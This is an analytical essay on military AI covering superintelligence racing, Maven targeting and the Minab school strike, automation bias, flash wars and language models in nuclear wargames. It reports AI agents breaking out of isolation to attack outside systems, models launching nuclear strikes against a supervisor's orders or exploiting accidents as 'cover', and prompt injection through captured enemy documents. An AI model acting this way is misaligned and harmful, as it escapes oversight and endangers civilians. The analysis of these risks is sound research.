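Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, although he recognises that AI companies have good commercial reasons to do so. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because haste makes companies careless, and because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which a state afraid of sabotage would give up first.

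### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which Rendall and colleagues cite on preventive war, uses the danger of attack as an argument against racing. Suppose the United States races because it believes that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that belief is correct, Chinese leaders can reach it too, and they then have as much reason to stop the American project as the United States has to finish it. A stronger argument for racing therefore also means that the race is more likely to provoke an attack.

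This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world but also expects China to let the United States build it first. But supporters of racing can respond in several ways.

One response is that Chinese leaders don't believe a lead in AI would be decisive. This may be true at present, but it is a poor basis for a public campaign. Officials in Beijing can read a congressional advisory commission's call for a new Manhattan Project, and it could change their leaders' minds.

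A supporter could also argue that US nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking. For the advantage to be decisive, American deterrence would then have to work until superintelligence exists, and Chinese deterrence would have to fail soon afterwards. Both could happen, but China would then have the strongest reason to attack just before the project succeeded, while its own deterrent still worked.

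Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a country if nobody could punish it for breaking its word. He mentions the possibility of training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the US government may not want to restrict itself that much. He also notes that a dominant United States might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth it, which could reassure Beijing a little.

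The United States could also accept the risk of attack and race anyway, on the grounds that China would otherwise build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman's argument about provoking an attack shows that racing is dangerous, but not that holding back is safer. Which is safer depends on whether China would also hold back and whether the United States could verify this.

Finally, an opponent can deny, as Fearon does, that superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power. If so, China would have much less reason to attack, but the United States would also have much less reason to race.

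## What goes wrong when AI enters command and weapons?

Armed forces can make serious mistakes with AI that is nowhere near superintelligence. The clearest recent case is the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. No one had corrected an old database record, and some of the staff who relied on it expected AI software to notice the problem. US commanders say that humans make the final decision on every target, but a human who is rushed and sees only what the software shows may have little control.

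### How a target passes through Maven

The Maven Smart System is a decision support system that the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024.

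Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The table follows one target through Maven, based on CSIS's account and a public demonstration described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The last column gives examples of possible errors.

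| Step | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors and intelligence databases supply data | A record is years out of date, or cloud hides part of the site |
| Detection | Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target | The software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher |
| Checking | An analyst confirms the label and sends the target on with a few clicks | The analyst trusts the label and does not look closely |
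| Matching | Software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | The ranking compares ways to hit the target, not reasons to leave it alone |
| Approval | An officer orders the strike | The officer has little time and sees only what the earlier steps passed on |
| Assessment | Sensors film the result | The film does not show who was inside the building |

Detection errors are the easiest failures to measure. In tests reported in 2024, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts managed 84%. The software has probably improved since then. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) said a change in the weather had made one of the algorithms less accurate. They noticed the problem and worked with the developers to fix it, which is easier in an exercise than in a war.

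Probasco is also the original source of the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. In a series of exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famous US targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but the saving Probasco reports is in staff. The corps was also firing at practice targets, so the comparison shows little about how often it would hit the wrong thing in a war.

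Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Language models may speed this up further. They can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and propose courses of action. CSIS cites an anonymous official's estimate that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Anthropic's Claude provided these functions when the war with Iran began.

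### Maven becomes permanent

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. According to a memo quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), the change would give Maven stable funding for long-term development. Palantir's contract had already grown from $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion.

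Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability, but he let officials change the timetable if any part of the move would slow delivery to troops. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that such a hurried transition had probably left security flaws. Accountability did not obviously improve either. Vincent quotes an anonymous source who said in November that the Army colonel who had been in charge of Maven no longer held the post.

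The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units, including the reserves, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Many of these users do routine work. The Marines, for example, now file situation reports through a Maven application.

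### The Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, at the start of the war. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the strike killed 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

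The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade. The school had its own entrances and a playground, and walls separated it from the compound. An American analyst noticed some of this as early as 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

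Several later checks could have caught the mistake. But the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack at the start of the war, which left less time to review targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for maintaining the data or spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake.

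Even if Palantir is right about the software, its product may still have a serious problem. A program that puts everything on one map can make an old record look as reliable as a picture taken that morning. Users who do not know which checks the software performs may assume that it performs a check they skipped. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

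Both newspapers took this account from Bloomberg, which relied on officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, so outsiders can't check how much each failure contributed. Officials might also prefer to blame software rather than their own cuts and deadlines.

### What is known about Iran and Gaza

US officials say openly that they used Maven against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to CSIS, they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, roughly three times that average. The Minab strike came at the start of the war, when the pace was fastest and there was least time to check targets.

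These totals do not show how many of the targets Maven found. Planners may have had many of them on file for years, as they had the site at Minab. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has ready.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans always decide what to attack and when. Press reports fill in some of what he left out. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision to hit it. He is probably right, since no report says that AI chose the school by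 itself, but this is an inference, not a finding of the inquiry.

The evidence about Gaza is thinner and more disputed. Israel's armed forces have used two AI systems there: Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender, which helps identify people suspected of belonging to armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name before a strike. The Israeli military said Lavender was merely a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to check every target independently.

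Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In a footnote citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike, but they do not examine the point further. If they are right, the commanders were more responsible than the software or rushed operators. The outcome for people on the list could still be the same. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the software marked 3,700 people by mistake. Nobody has published enough to show how many of them Israeli forces attacked.

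### Do people believe the machine too easily?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice that they thought came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

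People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice, with an estimated probability of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to advice.

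Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. To see who followed bad advice from the AI, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
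| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with such advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging automation bias, because the row above it includes rounds in which the advice was correct. The last row also adjusts for age, sex, background in AI and practice scores. The cadets did much better than the public, but they still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

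Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably far too high. Judging by the number of rounds they counted, they seem to have included people who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change.

The results are encouraging for military training, but they don't prove that training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. No one in the experiment had a commander demanding hundreds of targets a day. Experienced officers might do better because they know the work, or worse because they have used a system for years without seeing it fail.

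A reliable system can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 targets and an alert analyst catches 8, so 2 get through. If a better version makes 5 mistakes, but the analyst now trusts it and catches only 2, then 3 get through.

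### Human approval in the Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows that a formal human decision to fire can be a weak safeguard. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed.

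Soldiers approved the shot, but a British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet's path changed. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

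Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a series of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The soldiers had the authority to refuse, but the only information they had time to use came from the machine that was wrong, and they had been trained to believe it. More careful soldiers might not have fixed this, because the Army had designed the job that way.

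People can also cause a disaster by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So requiring crews always to distrust the computer would not be safe either.

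### The faults of general-purpose models

A Patriot computer does little besides track objects in the sky. The language models that armed forces now buy can read reports, write plans and use other software, and their failures are harder to notice.

One problem is that language models can be confidently wrong. They produce plausible text, and their false statements usually read as smoothly as their true ones. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author. In a headquarters, a model might merge two men with the same name into one suspect and write a convincing summary of his movements.

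People cannot check all of this work by hand at the present scale. Terrill reports that Maven helps process about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people eight hours. If the software misread one page in a thousand, it would make 6,000 errors a day. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones mattered.

An enemy can also manipulate a model through the documents it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and those documents as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. A militia that expected US forces to capture its files could add a line telling any AI system to describe a certain warehouse as a clinic. Developers train models to resist this, but their defences sometimes fail. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration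 of Military Power* that enemies may also corrupt the data or the model. Armies have always used decoys, but a trick that works on a shared model could work in every headquarters that uses it.

The third fault is acting beyond instructions. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It happened in the 2026 break-ins that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Anthropic's models got into outside systems during tests the company had set up incorrectly.

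Some features of these incidents do not apply to military networks. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so they had the tools and a reason to break into systems. A model that can only summarise reports has no such tools. The Pentagon's secret networks are also cut off from the public internet, so an agent there could not easily reach a private company.

That separation is only partly reassuring, because the laboratories thought they had contained their agents too. An agent inside a secret network could also reach many systems without leaving it, since Maven was built to connect systems that used to be separate. The tendency to pursue a measurable goal by unwanted means could carry over as well. If officers rewarded an agent for shortening the time between detection and strike, it might learn to mark checks as complete when nobody had done them.

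There is no public evidence of such an incident on a military network. The risk will depend mostly on what armed forces let agents do. It would be small if an agent drafted a plan for a human to read, and much larger if it could change target records or send orders to drones.

### Can AI make force more accurate?

Supporters of military AI argue that people already make terrible mistakes, often because they are tired or overloaded. Stanley said that analysts who watched drone video for 16 hours a day missed things. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that militaries could misidentify fewer targets by using AI. It describes systems that pause an attack if they detect civilians passing through the area or symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

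Minab also supports their side. The playground was visible from space for years, and software could have compared every site on the target list with recent images. No human staff could do that for thousands of targets in a few days. If the Pentagon had used such a tool before the war, the school might well have come off the list.

But the evidence that AI has made force more accurate in practice is weak. The Belfer Center gives reasons to expect fewer mistakes but no test results. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for speed, staff and numbers of targets. A proper test would compare how often forces hit the wrong target with and without the software in similar conditions, but the Pentagon has not published one.

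Better accuracy also would not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes and 2 hit the wrong target. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force make 1,000 strikes, 10 will hit the wrong target. A commander could use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. US forces did much more of the latter at the start of the war with Iran.

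### Flash war

Errors could spread much faster if automated forces were fighting each other. Paul Scharre, who also described the battlefield singularity, calls this danger a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs made the fall worse by reacting to each other's sales.

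In a flash war, one side's system misclassifies a harmless movement as an attack and fires. The other side's system correctly detects the shot and fires back, which the first system registers as confirmation of the original attack. Both systems operate as their designers intended, yet they start a battle that nobody wanted. By the time an officer understands what is happening, both sides may have suffered real losses that give them a reason to retaliate.

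Whether such an exchange grows depends on rules that people set beforehand. Suppose each system replies within two seconds, using 20% more force than it just received. The 30th reply comes within a minute and is about 237 times as strong as the first shot. If each reply instead uses 20% less force, the exchange shrinks to almost nothing. But neither side knows the other's rules, and each can test its own rules only against a simulated enemy.

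No one can stop both sides of a battle the way a stock exchange can stop trading when prices fall too fast. A government could require human approval before its forces fire back, but as Scharre described, a force that waits for its officers may lose to one that does not. Human approval would also help less if the officers on both sides relied on software to understand what was happening. Annett and Giordano point out that AI systems increasingly filter the options commanders see.

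Physical limits make a flash war, a very fast war between autonomous weapons, less likely than a very fast market crash. Drones have to fly to their targets, and a force that fires everything in the first minute has no weapons left. The risk is highest where weapons are already close together, such as drone swarms on a disputed border, or where they need no travel time, as in computer networks. The consequences would be worst if the fighting reached nuclear forces. No flash war has happened, and most armed forces still lack enough autonomous weapons to fight a large one.

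## Would AI make escalation to nuclear war more likely?

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no government lets a machine launch a missile. In a crisis, leaders might rely on AI-generated warnings, summaries and plans that nobody had time to check. In simulated crises, language models often threaten nuclear attacks and sometimes launch them, but the results depend so heavily on the simulation's rules and wording that they are weak evidence about real wars. Some uses of AI could make war less likely by giving leaders more time to think.

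### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run the foreign policy of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. The simulation began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and a separate model described the consequences of each day's actions, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare.

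Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly. Later writers sometimes exaggerate this by describing the models as much more aggressive than the humans.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of them trained to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not make the models safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

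Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published the best-known test of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

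On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action. The choice did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scored each option between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game.

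The table shows how often each model reached the main nuclear levels in its 14 games.

| Highest levels reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or more (tactical nuclear use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more (threat to destroy cities) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games. News reports described this as nuclear use, which is slightly misleading because two of the options above 450 are only threats. A model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the error is probably small.

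The bottom row is more misleading. To represent accidents, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing a model's chosen nuclear option with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this count of two accidental wars and one deliberate one.

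None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing badly, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Opponents backed off after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks, and less often after actual nuclear use.

### How the rules affect the results

The rules of Payne's game partly explain why the models escalated. A leader who showed restraint lost territory unless the opponent also held back. Nuclear weapons destroyed some of both sides' forces, but the game included no civilian deaths, ruined harvests or public to answer to. Because the game ended after the last turn, a model that was behind at that point had little to lose by using nuclear weapons.

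GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in all eight of them, but in only one of its six games without a deadline. It also won six of the eight games with a deadline, after losing every open-ended game against another model. The games had different storylines, however, and some encouraged an attack. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation".

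In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Rian Touchent, a researcher in Paris, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival and win immediately, with no chance of retaliation. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in every English run, even when its side was certain to win without one.

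The wording of the prompt also strongly affected the results. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs in the version where its side was already winning. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the English launch rate to 93%. A military that tested a model with one set of instructions would learn little about how it behaved with another.

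Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results. They work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times. In the crisis and war scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22%.

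GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, which makes it easier to see how much the design matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leads a country in a game that rewards escalation | 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | Advises a country that can destroy a defenceless rival | 100% of English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a country in one of many different crises | Under 2% of answers |

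The results in the first and last rows are closer than they look, because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had chosen that level on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or 11%, which is far above 2% but also far below 95%.

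### What the games leave out

Payne did not have humans play the same game, so he compares the models with history, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But no real leader has faced the game's conditions, in which a nuclear attack wins territory and play stops on turn 15. People also do things in board games that they would never do in office. Without human players under the same rules, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group of them.

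Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames between models provide evidence about models, not about human crises. An ordinary wargame is useful mainly because its organisers can watch people reason under pressure and question them afterwards. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data.

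This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who took part in the 2024 studies and runs wargames at Stanford, said that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and added, "We don't really know why that is" (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

Payne's models also played leaders rather than advisers. They acted alone, and their choices took effect immediately. People can reject an adviser's recommendation, although automation bias makes them less likely to do so. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues are closer to this advisory role, but they do not show whether a president would follow a model's recommendation.

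Inconsistent advice may be a more immediate problem than aggressive advice. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, five runs of a crisis question all produced the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, an officer who asked once would have a 40% chance of receiving that advice and would not know that the model's answers varied.

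The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers for North Korea but 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. But an American officer who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might overestimate the danger.

### AI without launch authority

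Leaders use nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. AI could influence almost every stage except the order itself. Fujimoto and Benz note that JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the information systems of all its forces, includes NC3 and relies on AI to organise and analyse the information.

A mistake would probably be most dangerous in early warning. Software could combine data from satellites and radars and estimate the probability that an attack has begun. But Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that nobody has suitable data to train it on, because nobody knows what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a warning system is right when it reports a 70% chance of attack.

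Real attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the software checks for an attack once a day, never misses one, and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. If there were one real attack in 100 years, the software would also raise about 36 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with a computer system called VRYAN. It estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack from spies' reports on signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the movements of senior officials. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent, so they sent worthless reports. Better software would not have fixed this, because the system depended on those reports.

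AI could also summarise intelligence. A president can't read thousands of intercepted messages in a crisis, but might read a model's one-page summary of them. If the summary left out that the main claim came from a single unreliable source, the president could make a reasonable decision based on a false picture.

Military planners, who normally give leaders several courses of action to compare, could also use a model to prepare those options. If the model listed three kinds of attack but left out negotiation, a hurried leader might never think of it. In a small test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about a crisis. Most of their alternatives combined the listed actions or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

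### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His instructions were to report the attack to his superiors. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he decided the system was wrong. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system misidentified as missile launches.

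Rodriguez writes that a report from Petrov would almost certainly have led to retaliation. That is hard to know, because more senior people would still have had to decide, and Soviet radars would not have detected any missiles. But it was a very tense year, and Petrov at least kept a false alarm from reaching leaders who already feared an American first strike.

Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. A simple program that counted launches would have relayed the alarm. A better one might have compared the number of missiles with what a first strike would need and concluded, as Petrov did, that the alarm was false, but only if it had learned to make that comparison. Petrov needed no preparation for this particular fault.

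One of Payne's scenarios was a rough version of this test. The models received intelligence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Claude noted that the intelligence was uncertain and began by returning its forces to their original positions. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn, although it believed that its opponent had been issuing final warnings for three turns. Two games are too few to establish that Claude would be a safe warning officer, but they show that the answer to Scharre's question could depend on which model an armed force buys.

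Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand", was a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later explained that the leadership first had to switch it on during a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the military command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a small crew in a deep bunker would receive authority to launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

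The dead hand is only partly a precedent for automating launch decisions, as Rendall and colleagues call it, because on Yarynich's account the last step still depended on people. But those people would have had almost no information except from the system, and their job was to complete the launch. An officer in that bunker would have found it much harder than Petrov did to doubt the system.

Perimeter may nevertheless have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who expects to die in the first strike has a strong reason to fire as soon as a warning arrives. With Perimeter switched on, Soviet leaders could wait to see whether the warning was real, because retaliation did not depend on their survival. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack.

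### More time and fewer misunderstandings

AI could also give leaders more time to decide by analysing warnings faster. Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If staff need 10 minutes to assess the warning and forces need another 10 to carry out an order, the leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cut the assessment to 4 minutes would give the leader 16. The leader benefits only if staff do not use the extra minutes for something else. A government that feared a disarming strike might order its forces to launch 6 minutes sooner.

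Better intelligence could also make a surprise attack harder to prepare in secret, so countries would fear one less. Scharre gives the example of Russia's build-up before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which the United States saw clearly enough to warn its allies. AI could search far more satellite images for similar signs. If a country can see that its rival's bombers are on the ground and its submarines are in port, it has less reason to believe a false alarm.

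Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI might be less vulnerable than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that cause wars, and could help monitor arms control agreements. But they warn that a crisis could overwhelm leaders with AI-generated information, some of it deliberately false. An enemy could also have secretly broken into a country's systems beforehand, leaving its leaders overconfident about their strength.

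The models in Payne's study often predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but misjudged them badly when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. In one game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, yet predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2's next move was a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

Only the side that had an accident knew it was one. The models could have explained this in a public statement, but Payne quotes models that planned to exploit the confusion instead, for example by using an accidental escalation as "cover" for a deliberate one. A real government would probably explain over a hotline, but it might have trouble convincing the other side.

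### Who has promised human control?

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such joint statement, and it appeared in accounts of the meeting rather than in a treaty.

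The following month, Biden signed a defence law making it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The law does not ban the use of AI in warning or planning. In 2023, members of Congress had proposed a stricter bill that would have banned federal spending on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, but Congress did not pass it.

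By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised some form of human control by August 2026: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, had not.

These promises mostly concern the final decision and leave a lot of room for AI in the steps leading up to it. If a president approved a launch after reading a false warning from a machine, a human would still be in control. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers informing the decision, which clearly includes warnings. But it requires only human "control and involvement", and a government could claim that an officer who looked at the software's output for 30 seconds had provided both.

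The promises also do not specify when the human has to decide. The Soviet leaders who switched on Perimeter and the officers in the bunker were all human, so a government could build a similar system today and say it had kept its promise. It could also change its policy in a crisis without telling anyone.

Rendall and colleagues think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground to their rivals. A 2022 North Korean law already calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means that a machine would launch the strike or that officers would follow orders prepared in advance.

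## Which rules already cover military AI, and do they reach frontier models?

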